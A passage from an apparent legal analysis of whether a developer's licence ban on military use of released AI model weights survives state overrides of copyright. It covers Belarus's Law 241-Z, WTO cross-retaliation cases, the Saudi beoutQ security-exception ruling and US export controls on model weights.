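Articles 1, 3 and 4 were due to expire at the end of 2024. Belarus extended the law that year, and both Losev and IIPA give December 31, 2026 as the new expiry date. As of early December 2026, Belarus does not appear to have announced a further extension, though it still could.

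If the law lapses, a transitional rule keeps imported goods already in the country legal. Article 1 has no such rule for software. A firm using the weights under the law would need the developer's permission again on January 1, 2027, at least to keep running them, and the ban on military use would regain whatever force it had before.

Belarus may already have prepared a replacement for Law 241-Z. The National Center of Intellectual Property (2026) reported in June that the lower house had approved a bill allowing compulsory licenses for copyright works. The center's list of statutes the bill would amend does not include Law 241-Z. Lukashenko signed the bill in July, but BelTA's *Belarus updates intellectual property legislation* (2026) mentions only the use of music, for a fee, in certain television programs and at major state events. If the final text also allows compulsory licenses for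 software, the government could override a developer's ban on military use after Law 241-Z expires, perhaps without showing that the developer is from an unfriendly state.

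## Intellectual property as trade retaliation

Belarus overrode foreign copyrights on its own authority. A WTO member can sometimes do so with the organization's permission, to penalize another member for breaking trade rules, even if the breach didn't involve intellectual property. Antigua and Barbuda, for example, is allowed to suspend American copyrights because the United States closed its market to Antiguan online casinos. Three countries have won rulings from WTO arbitrators in favor of such suspensions, but none appears to have carried one out.

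### How a country gets permission

A country that retaliates in a trade dispute usually raises tariffs on the other side's goods. Cross-retaliation means answering a violation in one field, such as services, by suspending obligations in another, such as copyright. The WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding sets out the procedure. Antigua's case, whose history the arbitrator recounts in the WTO's *United States* (2007), went through these steps:

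1. A panel rules against a member. Antigua complained about American laws against remote gambling, and in April 2005 the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every WTO member sits, adopted a ruling in its favor.
2. The losing member gets time to comply. The United States had until April 3, 2006.
3. If the two sides disagree about whether it has complied, another panel decides. In 2007 the panel found that the United States had not.
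4. The two sides can negotiate compensation, usually in the form of better market access. If they fail, the winner can ask to suspend obligations, and it must name an annual amount and the fields it has in mind.
5. The losing member can object. An arbitrator then decides how much the winner may suspend and whether it may do so in another field. Neither side can appeal.
6. The Dispute Settlement Body grants a request that fits the arbitrator's decision unless every member, including the one that made the request, agrees to refuse it.

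Article 22 of the Understanding also sets the order in which a government must consider what to suspend. It must start with the sector where the violation happened, then consider other sectors under the same agreement. It may turn to a different agreement only if these options are not "practicable or effective" and the circumstances are serious enough. Copyright, trademarks and patents each count as a separate sector, so the request must name the ones the government wants to suspend.

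The arbitrator in Antigua's case took "practicable" to mean that a country could apply the measure, and "effective" to mean that the measure was strong enough to induce compliance. If retaliation in the same sector fails either test, a government may seek to retaliate in another sector or under another agreement. It has some room for judgment in deciding whether the tests are met. In Ecuador's case, reproduced in the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2000* (2002), the arbitrators asked only whether Ecuador had considered the facts objectively and could plausibly have reached its conclusion.

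The United States could now stop this procedure at the first step by appealing a ruling against it. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear appeals since December 2019, and the Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending. The EU, Brazil, China and others have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. A country that won a new case against the United States might therefore never be able to request cross-retaliation.

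### Ecuador and the banana dispute

Ecuador challenged European import rules that favored bananas from former colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. In November 1999 it asked to suspend $450 million a year in obligations to the 13 EU countries other than Denmark and the Netherlands.

The arbitrators cut the amount to $201.6 million a year, which the Dispute Settlement Body authorized on May 18, 2000, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS27*. Ecuador had to start with imported consumer goods and wholesale services, and could use intellectual property only for the remainder. It could suspend only the rights of performers, record producers and broadcasters, rights in industrial designs, and rights in geographical indications, which reserve product names such as Champagne for producers from a particular place.

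Ecuador could have let a factory in Quito press European CDs without the record company's consent, but it had no permission to suspend copyright in European software, because computer programs were not on the list. The award would not have helped a Quito firm that wanted to put a European developer's weights into a targeting system. It did not affect American developers' rights either, because it concerned only European owners.

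Ecuador never carried out the suspension, according to 渡邊 (2008), in *EC－バナナの輸入、販売及び流通のための制度 21.5条パネル（第2回）*. It reached an understanding with the EU on April 30, 2001, and a later WTO document records that this ended its right to suspend. After the award, Ecuador had said it would still prefer compensation to retaliation, the advocacy group Third World Network reported. The group added that a developing country may be unable to retaliate without damaging its own economy.

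### Antigua and the online casinos

Antigua asked for $3.4 billion a year, while the United States put Antigua's loss at $500,000. In December 2007 the arbitrator set the amount at $21 million.

The two governments also argued over whether Antigua needed to retaliate through intellectual property. Antigua bought about $100 million of services a year from the United States, so in theory it could have blocked $21 million of those imports instead. The arbitrator accepted Antigua's argument that blocking American transport, insurance or telecommunications services would raise prices for Antiguans and hardly affect the United States.

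Antigua could therefore suspend protection of American copyright and related rights, trademarks, industrial designs, patents and undisclosed information (trade secrets). This list is much broader than Ecuador's. It covers computer programs and, because it includes trade secrets, even weights that a developer has never released.

The United States warned that Antiguan internet operators might offer pirated works in other countries, and asked the arbitrator to make Antigua explain how it would stay within the $21 million limit. Antigua declined, saying it would decide what to suspend once it had permission. The arbitrator expressed regret but did not insist. Antigua must stay within the limit, and the United States can start a new dispute if it thinks Antigua has exceeded it.

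Antigua waited until January 2013 to obtain its authorization from the Dispute Settlement Body. Intellectual Property Watch's *WTO Antigua To Retaliate Against US By Suspending IP Rights Protection* (2013) reported that Antigua rejected the American description of its plan as piracy, on the grounds that the WTO had authorized it. Press reports at the time described a government-run website that would sell American entertainment without paying the owners. But Intellectual Property Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014) found that Antigua had still not suspended anything by June 2014.

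The two governments negotiated instead, without success. In 2017 Antigua's representative told the Dispute Settlement Body that the latest American offer was worth less than $2 million and that bringing the case had cost more (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017). At $21 million a year, Antigua's losses since the award had reached about $200 million by then.

The US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, lists the dispute as pending. As of December 2026, Antigua does not appear to have settled it or suspended any American rights. Wohl's *The Antigua-United States*, a trade analyst's article for the US International Trade Commission, suggests that suspending intellectual property rights may give a small country more leverage over a large one but may be difficult and expensive to administer, which could explain the delay.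 Antigua also depends largely on tourism, much of it American, so it has good reason to avoid a wider dispute.

### Brazil and the cotton subsidies

Brazil won a case against American cotton subsidies and export credit guarantees. It asked for $2.681 billion a year in retaliation, and in August 2009 the arbitrators awarded $294.7 million (McGivern 2009). The award had a fixed part of $147.3 million and a variable part that depended on how much the United States spent on the guarantees (Congressional Research Service 2011).

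Brazil had listed the same five categories of intellectual property as Antigua, but the arbitrators let it cross-retaliate only if its total authorized retaliation for the year exceeded a threshold based on its imports from the United States. USTR put the threshold for 2007 at $409.7 million. The arbitrators reasoned that Brazil, unlike Antigua, imported enough American goods to retaliate effectively through tariffs, at least up to the threshold. Third World Network reported that Brazil could suspend obligations on intellectual property or services only for the amount above it.

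The initial total of $294.7 million was below the threshold, so the award did not yet allow Brazil to suspend American copyrights. The variable part then rose, and Brazil calculated a total of $829.3 million for 2010. *Brazil's WTO Case Against US Cotton* (2010) reports that Brazil planned to put tariffs on goods worth $561 million and use the remaining $268.3 million for cross-retaliation, chiefly against copyrights and patents. Brazil's final list, published in March 2010, covered goods worth about $591 million and left about $238 million for cross-retaliation.

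Brazil's preparations went further than Ecuador's or Antigua's. In February 2010, the government issued a decree, which became Law 12.270 that June, to give itself the power under domestic law to suspend foreigners' intellectual property rights. It then opened a public consultation on which rights to suspend. IISD's *WTO gives Brazil the green light to retaliate against U.S. cotton subsidies* mentions an earlier threat against American drug patents.

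Before Brazil's retaliation took effect, the United States agreed in 2010 to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and Brazil postponed the measures. In 2014 the two countries ended the dispute with a final payment of $300 million, and Brazil gave up its right to retaliate. USTR's *Subsidies on Upland Cotton* lists the case as concluded.

Brazil's settlement with the United States is the best evidence that threatening intellectual property can work, though Brazil was also threatening tariffs on more than twice as much trade. American drug companies and film studios had reason to lobby for a settlement, but so did every exporter whose goods were on the tariff list.

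### What an authorization would do to a ban on military use

Suppose Brazil wins a new right to retaliate against the United States, this time including software copyright, and the targeting firm is in São Paulo.

The authorization alone would not help the firm, because Brazilian copyright law would remain in force until Brazil changed it. If Brazil then suspended American software copyrights, the ban on military use would no longer work as a condition of the license.

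Any contract the firm had made with the developer would formally survive, since none of the three awards deals with private contracts.

The United States might also object under the Berne Convention, which binds Brazil separately from TRIPS. The arbitrators in Ecuador's case declined to decide whether a WTO-authorized suspension could still violate treaties outside the WTO.

The suspension does not protect the firm if it sells its system abroad. The arbitrators told Ecuador that its authorization would not reduce other members' obligations under TRIPS, including their duty to act against pirated goods at the border. They encouraged Ecuador to suspend rights only for goods meant for its own market. Under a footnote to Article 51 of TRIPS, a copy made without the owner's consent is pirated if making it would have been an infringement in the importing country. If Dutch copyright law covers weights,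 Dutch customs could therefore stop a Brazilian drone that carried the modified weights, even though the firm had built it lawfully.

However, customs officers do not inspect downloads. If the firm emailed the weights to a Dutch customer, the developer would have to find that customer and sue under Dutch law. The American worry about Antiguan websites applies more strongly to model weights than to shipped CDs.

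The suspension must also be temporary, and under Article 22.8 of the Understanding it ends once the losing member has removed the violation or the two sides have settled. A civilian app maker may accept that risk, but a weapons program can last for decades, and a firm that planned to keep adapting the model would need the developer's permission again once the two governments settled their cotton dispute. An unrestricted model such as Qwen would be a safer basis for such a program.

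In the meantime, the developer loses income over cotton subsidies it does not set, just as American film studios had no control over American gambling law. The developer has no obvious claim against Brazil, which is acting with WTO permission, and WTO rules do not require the United States to compensate it. Under a typical compulsory license, the owner would at least receive a fee.

### Counting free weights against $21 million

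A suspension must also stay within its annual amount, and it is hard to calculate how much the use of a free model adds to the total. Suppose Antigua suspends copyright in American software, and 30 local organizations use the developer's model in ways its license forbids. The developer spent $100 million on training. It gives the weights away but also sells companies a supported edition, with the same restrictions, for $50,000 a year. Antigua could count the use in at least three ways.

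| What Antigua counts | Amount for 30 users | Share of the $21 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| The license fee for the free weights | $0 | 0% |
| The price of the paid edition | $1.5 million | 7% |
| The cost of training the model | $100 million | 476% |

No arbitrator has had to choose among these. The arbitrator in Antigua's case acknowledged that intellectual property rights are harder to value than tariffs, and asked for a form of suspension transparent enough for others to check the total.

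Training cost looks like the worst measure. The cap reflects the trade that Antigua lost, so it is natural to compare it with the trade that American owners lose, and the developer keeps its model and all its customers outside Antigua. The price of the paid edition is a better measure, and American courts have accepted a similar comparison in the dispute over Ghostscript. But the developer here would not have sold the forbidden use at any price, so it did not lose a sale.

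That leaves the license fee, which is zero. On this basis, Antigua could let any number of organizations ignore the ban on military use and still have its full $21 million allowance for films and music. Because the cap is set in dollars, it gives little protection to a restriction the developer never priced. The United States could object and start a new dispute, but it would have to put a dollar value on the developer's wish to keep its model out of weapons.

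The same calculation makes a free model a poor target for retaliation. Antigua wants to pressure American companies into lobbying Washington to settle, and a developer that loses no revenue has less reason to lobby than a film studio. Brazil threatened drug patents, which earn a great deal of money. A government would probably affect released weights only if it suspended copyright in all American software, or if its armed forces wanted a particular model and it used the trade dispute mainly as an excuse.

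### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

Large jurisdictions have passed laws that let them restrict foreign intellectual property without waiting for the WTO. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, Regulation 2023/2675, has been in force since December 2023. It applies if another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or one of its members change a policy.

An annex lists the possible responses, which include tariffs, limits on services and exclusion from public contracts. The EU may also restrict the protection or commercial exploitation of intellectual property rights held by the other country's nationals, departing from its TRIPS obligations if necessary. The annex does not exclude copyright or software.

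The European Commission first examines the other country's conduct, normally within four months. The member states then decide by qualified majority, usually within eight to ten weeks, whether that conduct amounts to coercion. Before adopting a response, the Commission must try to resolve the matter through talks and get the support of a committee of member states. The response may not exceed the injury to the EU, and the Commission must consider its effects on European businesses.

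The Commission calculates the amount of retaliation itself, whereas an outside arbitrator set Antigua's at $21 million. A rights owner could challenge the resulting measure in the EU's courts, citing Article 17 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects intellectual property. Those courts tend to give the EU institutions wide discretion in trade policy, but a measure that removed an owner's rights entirely would be easier to challenge than one that limited them.

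It is unclear whether the WTO would accept such a measure. The EU relies on the customary right of states to answer another state's unlawful act with proportionate countermeasures. Critics point to Article 23 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, which forbids members to decide for themselves that another member has violated WTO rules. The EU can reply that it is responding to coercion, which violates international law whether or not it also violates a WTO agreement. No panel has ruled on the argument.

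The instrument came close to its first use in January 2026. President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plans for Greenland, and President Macron of France called for the EU to invoke the instrument. Trump withdrew the threat within days. As of December 2026, the EU does not appear to have adopted any response under the instrument, including on intellectual property.

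Such a response would matter to the American developer even if the targeting firm were outside the EU. If the firm fine-tuned the model on rented German servers, an EU measure against American copyright owners could remove the developer's claim over the copies made there. If the firm's own country had also suspended American rights, the developer would then have no copyright claim in either country.

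### Brazil's Economic Reciprocity Law

Brazil passed its Economic Reciprocity Law, Law 15.122, in April 2025. The law allows the government to respond to another country's unilateral measures if they interfere with Brazil's sovereign choices, undermine its trade agreements or impose environmental demands stricter than Brazil's own rules. The government may restrict imports and suspend trade concessions, investment concessions and intellectual property obligations.

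The law requires countermeasures to be as proportionate as possible to the economic harm, and reserves those affecting intellectual property for exceptional cases in which other measures would be inadequate. It also provides for public consultation and diplomatic talks. A July 2025 decree created a committee of ministers that can adopt provisional countermeasures more quickly.

The decree came days after Trump announced 50 percent tariffs on many Brazilian goods, partly in response to the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Brazilian press reports discussed drug patents as a possible target, and in August Brazil's government began the formal process for countermeasures. It continued to negotiate, and in November the United States exempted beef, coffee and other farm products. As of December 2026, Brazil does not appear to have suspended any American intellectual property rights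 under the law.

Brazil's threat is more credible than Antigua's because Brazil has a large market and already drafted many of the necessary rules for the cotton dispute. But its legal basis is weaker than in 2010, when the WTO had given Brazil permission to retaliate within limits. If Brazil acted on its own judgment, as the 2025 law allows, the United States could accuse it of violating TRIPS, although the United States' own tariffs would make that complaint awkward.

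### Would the developer lose the restriction or only the royalties?

None of these laws mentions use restrictions. Whether the developer's ban on military use survived would depend on which measure the government chose. Law 12.270, which Brazil wrote for the cotton dispute, covers computer programs along with most other intellectual property. It lets the government suspend or limit rights, change how owners obtain or enforce them, block royalty payments to foreign owners, or put a charge on those payments. The government could presumably take the same measures under the 2025 law.

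| Measure | Effect on a paid license | Effect on a free license that bans military use |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking royalty payments abroad | The owner cannot collect its money | None |
| Charging a levy on royalties | The owner receives less | None |
| Suspending the copyright | Users need not pay for permission | The condition disappears, though a contract may remain |
| Refusing injunctions but allowing damages | The owner can still claim the fee | The ban remains, but the developer can probably recover little |

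If Brazil blocked royalties, a Brazilian company that paid for American software would still owe the money and still have to follow the license. A developer that charges nothing would have no royalties to lose, and the targeting firm would still be bound by its license. Antigua, by contrast, reportedly planned to sell American entertainment itself. Its customers would have had permission from the state rather than the owner, as under a compulsory license.

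The last row, where foreign owners can claim damages but not injunctions, is less obvious. A government might consider this measure moderate, and for most software companies it would be, because the damages would roughly replace the license fee. But a developer that gave its model away has no fee to replace, and an injunction was the only remedy it wanted. The EU's wording, "restrictions on the protection" of intellectual property, is broad enough to permit such a measure.

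A government that wanted money or leverage but did not want to help arms makers could easily preserve the ban. It could limit its measure to royalties, exclude works that their owners distribute for free, or require users to follow every license term except payment. TRIPS would allow any of these, since a government permitted to suspend an obligation may suspend only part of it. But trade officials choose their measures to hurt exporters, and they might not consider the ban when doing so.

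## Saudi Arabia, beoutQ and the security exception

A government can also depart from TRIPS without asking the WTO first, by invoking Article 73, the agreement's security exception. Only one panel appears to have ruled on that article, in a dispute over beoutQ, a pirate broadcaster that copied a Qatari company's sports channels. Saudi copyright law forbade this, but the Saudi authorities did not enforce it.

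### The break with Qatar and the pirate channels

The Qatari company beIN held exclusive rights to show many of the world's biggest sports events in Saudi Arabia, its most important market in the region. On June 5, 2017, Saudi Arabia and several other countries broke off relations with Qatar. They accused it of supporting terrorism and extremism, which Qatar denied. Saudi Arabia closed its borders to Qataris and gave those already in the country 14 days to leave. According to the WTO panel report *Saudi Arabia* (2020), the Saudi government also blocked beIN's website and banned payments to the company.

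beoutQ appeared that August. It took ten of beIN's channels, put its own logo over beIN's and rebroadcast them within seconds. Shops across Saudi Arabia sold its set-top boxes for roughly $90 to $110, and its website offered advertising packages for 2.5 million riyals (about $667,000). beIN counted 33,488 sports events and 3,447 television episodes that beoutQ had copied since March 2018.

beIN and other copyright owners repeatedly sent the Saudi authorities evidence. Technical studies traced the broadcasts to satellites operated by Arabsat and linked beoutQ to Selevision, a Saudi company that had once distributed beIN's channels. Saudi Arabia answered that it had received no credible evidence. During the 2018 World Cup, Saudi municipalities advertised public screenings, and several of the advertisements showed beoutQ's pictures.

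### Why beIN could not find a lawyer

beIN could in theory have sued under Saudi copyright law, but every Saudi law firm it approached declined the case. Seven football organizations, including FIFA and the Premier League, had the same experience. They contacted nine firms, which either refused or accepted and later withdrew.

No Saudi statute forbade lawyers from representing Qataris. But just after the break in relations, Saudi news outlets reported that anyone who expressed sympathy for Qatar online could face five years in prison or a fine of 3 million riyals (about $800,000). The panel admitted that these threats concerned social media, not legal work. It gave weight to an email from a firm that had represented beIN in a different matter. The email said the Saudi competition authority had threatened to stop the firm's services unless it accepted papers for beIN in a new case. The panel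 reasoned that if officials could press a firm to act for beIN, they could also press firms not to. It could think of no other plausible reason why every firm had refused.

The panel concluded that Saudi Arabia had violated Article 42 of TRIPS, which entitles rights holders to be represented by independent legal counsel in civil cases. Saudi Arabia objected that rights holders could have complained to its intellectual property authority by email, without a lawyer, and that none had. Qatar replied that the authority did not start work until 2019, after the dispute began. The panel declined to reopen the point.

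Qatar also challenged a Saudi government circular of June 2017 that threatened unlicensed distributors with "the loss of the legal right to protect any related intellectual property rights". This was the closest Saudi Arabia came to suspending beIN's rights, but Qatar could not show that any official had applied the circular to beIN. The panel refused to speculate about how a Saudi court would treat it.

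### Why the written law was not enough

Article 61 requires members to provide for criminal penalties "to be applied" at least to wilful copyright piracy on a commercial scale. Saudi law contained such penalties, but the panel held that a government does not meet this duty merely by passing a statute. Members need not prosecute every suspected pirate, and the panel did not define how much prosecution is enough. But beoutQ's entire business was piracy, the owners had supplied extensive evidence, and the authorities had opened no criminal case.

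Saudi officials claimed to have seized thousands of illegal devices. The panel did not find this persuasive because Saudi Arabia had seized beoutQ's boxes for lack of a broadcasting license, the same reason it seized beIN's boxes.

A country can therefore violate TRIPS by failing to enforce its copyright law, even if the law itself meets every requirement. The panel did not decide whether Saudi Arabia had also breached the national treatment obligation or the copyright provisions.

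### The test for the security exception

Under Article 73(b)(iii), a member may take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in time of war or another emergency in international relations. The WTO's main agreement on trade in goods contains the same exception. A panel first interpreted it in a dispute over Russian limits on Ukrainian road and rail transit, and ruled for Russia (the WTO's *Russia* (2019)). The Saudi panel turned that reasoning into four questions:

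1. Was there a war or other emergency in international relations?
2. Did the government act during it?
3. Did the government describe its essential security interests well enough for a panel to check the connection?
4. Could the measure plausibly protect those interests, or is it too remote from the emergency?

A panel decides the first two questions itself. An emergency can be an armed conflict, a serious crisis or general instability, but an ordinary political or economic dispute does not qualify unless it affects defense or public order. Governments have wide discretion on the third question. The fourth rests on good faith and is meant to catch governments that relabel commercial interests as security interests.

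The panel found that the complete break with Qatar and the accusations of terrorism showed an emergency that had lasted since June 5, 2017. beoutQ started two months later, during the emergency. Saudi Arabia described its interest as protecting itself from terrorism and extremism. Qatar called this too vague, but the panel accepted it.

Denying beIN a lawyer met the test in the fourth question. Saudi Arabia's policy was to end all contact with Qataris, and it had already expelled them and closed its borders. Keeping them away from Saudi lawyers and courts could plausibly be part of that policy.

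Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute beoutQ did not qualify for the security exception. Saudi prosecutors could have charged its operators without anyone in the country dealing with a Qatari. The piracy also hurt rights holders from countries that were not involved in the dispute between Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Brazil told the panel that it did not see how any country's security could depend on letting a pirate operate.

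The first half of this ruling seems generous to Saudi Arabia. Asked directly, Saudi Arabia had told the panel it was not claiming that any measure Qatar listed, except perhaps the travel ban, was necessary for its security. Qatar treated this as a concession, but the panel read the security defense as covering the whole case, partly because Saudi Arabia could hardly call a measure necessary while denying that it existed. The panel also did not explain why a policy of avoiding Qataris would stop European football leagues from hiring Saudi lawyers.

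### Who decides what security requires?

The United States and Bahrain argued in the Saudi case that each government judges the exception for itself, because "which it considers" applies to the whole provision, including whether an emergency exists. Brazil, Canada, the EU, Japan and Russia thought a panel should decide whether an emergency exists. The United Arab Emirates agreed with them but wanted the panel to assess the break with Qatar as a whole, not each measure separately, an approach under which a government could excuse almost any measure by attaching it to a larger policy.

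The text of Article 73(b) favors review, because it lists the circumstances in which a government may act, and the list would limit very little if each government could decide that a listed circumstance existed. The better American argument is the practical one that a government won't withdraw a measure it thinks is vital to its security just because a trade panel disagrees.

In March 2026 the United States proposed that WTO members adopt its view of the security exception as an official interpretation. A panel would then only note in its report that a government had invoked the exception. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) compares this with a proposal from December 2024. Under the earlier proposal, the injured country could still have brought a non-violation complaint, which seeks compensation for lost trade benefits whether or not the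 measure broke a rule. At that time, however, WTO members had agreed not to bring such complaints under TRIPS. An official interpretation requires a three-quarters majority, and members do not appear to have adopted one.

Panels have kept reviewing security claims under the matching exception for goods. In December 2022 they rejected the United States' security defenses for its tariffs on steel and aluminum and for its rule that goods from Hong Kong be labeled "China". The panels did not think the situations were serious enough to be emergencies in international relations. The United States appealed the rulings.

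A January 2026 ruling against American clean-energy tax credits does not bear on the question, because the United States relied entirely on the exception for public morals (ASIL's *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*). The United States appealed that ruling too (LexisNexis's *WTO establishes panel on India automotive incentives and receives US tax appeal*).

### How the dispute ended

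Both governments claimed to have won. Qatar's Ministry of Commerce and Industry, in *Saudi Arabia found in breach of World Trade Organization obligations*, welcomed the finding on beoutQ. The Saudi Gazette reported that the panel had "fully accepted" the security defense and had not found any pirate based in the kingdom. The Gazette's first claim is wrong, because the panel rejected the defense for the failure to prosecute. Its second is misleading, since the panel found sufficient evidence that people or companies under Saudi criminal jurisdiction ran beoutQ.

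Within a week of the report, Saudi Arabia's intellectual property authority announced that it would block 231 infringing websites, but in July the government revoked beIN's permission to broadcast (World IP Review's *Saudi Arabia defends IP system despite TRIPS breach*).

Saudi Arabia appealed the panel's ruling on July 28, 2020. The Appellate Body had no members to hear the case, according to antidumping.vn's *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures* (2020), so the ruling never became binding. In September 2026 the United States blocked the appointment of new members for the hundredth time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

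Diplomacy ended the dispute instead. Saudi Arabia and Qatar restored relations in January 2021, Saudi Arabia reportedly lifted its ban on beIN that October, and the two governments formally ended the WTO case in April 2022. beoutQ had stopped its satellite broadcasts in August 2019, ten months before the panel reported, so the ruling cannot have caused the shutdown.

The EU and China avoided this outcome in a patent dispute. According to World Trade Scanner, they had agreed to use arbitration in place of an appeal, and the EU did so in 2025. A government that has already lost before a panel usually has little reason to agree to arbitration.

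### Could a state at war override the license?

Suppose the targeting firm's country belongs to the WTO, is at war with a neighbor, and decrees that companies supplying its army may copy foreign software despite any license restrictions. The American developer persuades the US government to bring a WTO complaint.

If copyright covers weights, the government would need the security exception to justify the decree, and would probably succeed. A war is the clearest kind of emergency, and defending the country is an essential security interest. The connection between the decree and that interest is also much closer than the one the Saudi panel accepted, because the software directly helps the army fight. The United States could point out that unrestricted models such as Qwen are available, but a panel would ask only whether the decree could plausibly help, not whether the army needed this particular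 model.

The developer's best reply is that the United States is not a party to the war. But Article 73 requires a war or emergency, and does not require that the owner's country be involved in it. In the Saudi case, harm to outsiders counted against the government because it suggested that tolerating piracy had nothing to do with Qatar, whereas an army's need for software does not depend on the programmers' nationality. A decree that let the public copy American films would be much harder to defend, unless the government could explain how the copying helped the war effort.

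A government may not need a war to invoke the security exception. Article 73(b)(ii), as reproduced by the Jean Monnet Program (2025), requires no emergency and covers action relating to the arms trade and to trade in other goods "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". A firm's sale of a targeting system to an army fits this wording well, but an army downloading the weights and adapting them itself fits less well, because it is not clear that any trade takes place.

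Article 44 of TRIPS also gives governments a less drastic option. A member whose law rules out an injunction can instead offer the owner a declaratory judgment and adequate compensation. The United States uses this option for its own purchases. If the federal government, or a contractor acting with its authorization, infringes a copyright, the owner can sue the government for money but cannot stop the use. The developer therefore could not use copyright to stop the American army from using its model either.

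The exception also has limits that help the developer. It excuses only violations of TRIPS, and the Berne Convention has no equivalent. A country that invoked the exception would still owe American authors their rights under Berne, though that treaty is weakly enforced.

A government could also leave the copyright in force but discourage lawyers from taking the developer's case. By the panel's reasoning in the Saudi case, it could justify this if it had cut off contact with Americans generally during a serious crisis. A country that still welcomes American businesses and visitors would find the argument much harder to make.

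### Would Article 61 cover an army's copies?

If there is no emergency and the country's prosecutors ignore the firm, the United States could argue that Article 61 requires the country to act, as it required Saudi Arabia to act against beoutQ.

It would first have to show piracy, not just a breach of contract. The *MDY* decision suggests that fine-tuned copies would support that claim better than unchanged ones.

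The copying must also be on a commercial scale. The Saudi panel adopted a definition from a 2009 ruling on Chinese law, under which infringement is measured against the usual extent of commercial activity for that product in that market. Suppose companies in the country typically run the model on 20 servers, and the army installs modified copies on 3,000 drones. The army is far above the benchmark by number of copies. But the 2009 panel also connected commercial scale with long-term profitability, and an army makes no profit. A single copy in a military laboratory would almost certainly fall short. Commercial scale is easier to show for the firm, because it sells the modified model.

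Evidence would also be a problem, because a weapons program is usually secret, whereas beoutQ broadcast its infringement to anyone with a set-top box. Governments need not prosecute every case, so one ignored complaint about one supplier would prove little. The United States would need a case closer to Qatar's, which showed that officials had strong evidence of obvious piracy and still did nothing.

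### What would the developer gain?

The developer cannot bring a WTO case itself, and its government may be reluctant to bring one. The United States would have to argue that a panel should reject another country's security claim while maintaining that panels may not review such claims. If members adopted the US proposal of 2026, the other country could end the inquiry just by invoking Article 73.

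A favorable ruling would come slowly and provide limited relief. The WTO set up the Saudi panel in December 2018, 16 months after beoutQ appeared, and the panel reported a year and a half later. It recommended that Saudi Arabia bring its conduct into line with TRIPS but awarded beIN nothing for past losses. A panel could not order the targeting firm to delete the weights either.

beIN had another option. In 2018 it began a $1 billion arbitration against Saudi Arabia under an investment agreement, which let it bring a claim without relying on Qatar. A developer that merely publishes weights online would struggle to use such an agreement, because it has probably invested nothing in the firm's country.

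The panel's findings of fact could still be useful in an American court. If the developer sued the firm in California, the firm might ask the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it belonged in the courts of the firm's own country. American judges grant such requests only if the foreign court is an adequate alternative. A finding that no lawyer there would represent the developer would be a strong reason to keep the case in California.

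## Export controls and withheld access

A government that suspends American copyrights changes only its own law. It cannot lift an American export control or make an American company send it a file. Export controls and refusals of service therefore work the same way whether or not a country respects foreign copyrights, but they work only while the developer still has something to withhold.

### How an export control works

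An export control forbids people to send certain goods, software or technology abroad without a government license. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most of the rules for civilian technology. If the developer sent controlled weights to the targeting firm without a license, prosecutors would charge the developer at home, without needing a foreign court's help. A willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

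American export controls define "export" broadly. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. Sending it on from one foreign country to another is a reexport, which can also require a license. The control therefore legally binds a middleman in Dubai who never dealt with the developer, but American officials can punish him only if he travels, has assets within their reach or needs American supplies.

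Publishing the weights removes most of this control, because the American regulations generally do not apply to published technology or software, including files that anyone can download from a public website. To count as published, the material must be available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A license that forbids military use but lets anyone share the weights does not restrict dissemination, so the weights probably still count as published. The exemption would be less certain if the license also forbade users to pass the weights to armies.

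The government could try to narrow the exemption, but it would face a free-speech objection. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government then loosened the rules. Bernstein had written his code himself, so a developer of weights would have a harder argument than he did. The lack of a human author weakens a claim to copyright in weights, and it could also weaken a claim that they are speech.

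### The American rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration added a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The control did not cover weights freely available to the public, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains.

The rule's basic threshold was 10^26 training operations, but according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule also exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If someone released a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a company could export a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 without a license. The reason was presumably that withholding a model achieves little if foreigners can download a better one. But operations are only a rough measure of how good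 a model is.

The rule never took practical effect. Companies were to comply from May 15, 2025, but that month BIS announced it would rescind the rule. BIS told its officials not to enforce it and said a replacement would follow, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

### The order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's AI models without issuing a new rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a company by notifying it. Anthropic needed a license for any export, reexport or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, and for access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*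 (2026).

Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, but reports differ on whether he explained the restrictions. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg, reports that he did not explain why they were necessary. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy seen by Reuters, reports that he noted the risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both reports can be true if he named the risk without giving evidence for it.

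Anthropic took both models offline the same day, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The order applied only to foreign nationals, but American customers lost access too, presumably because Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality that quickly.

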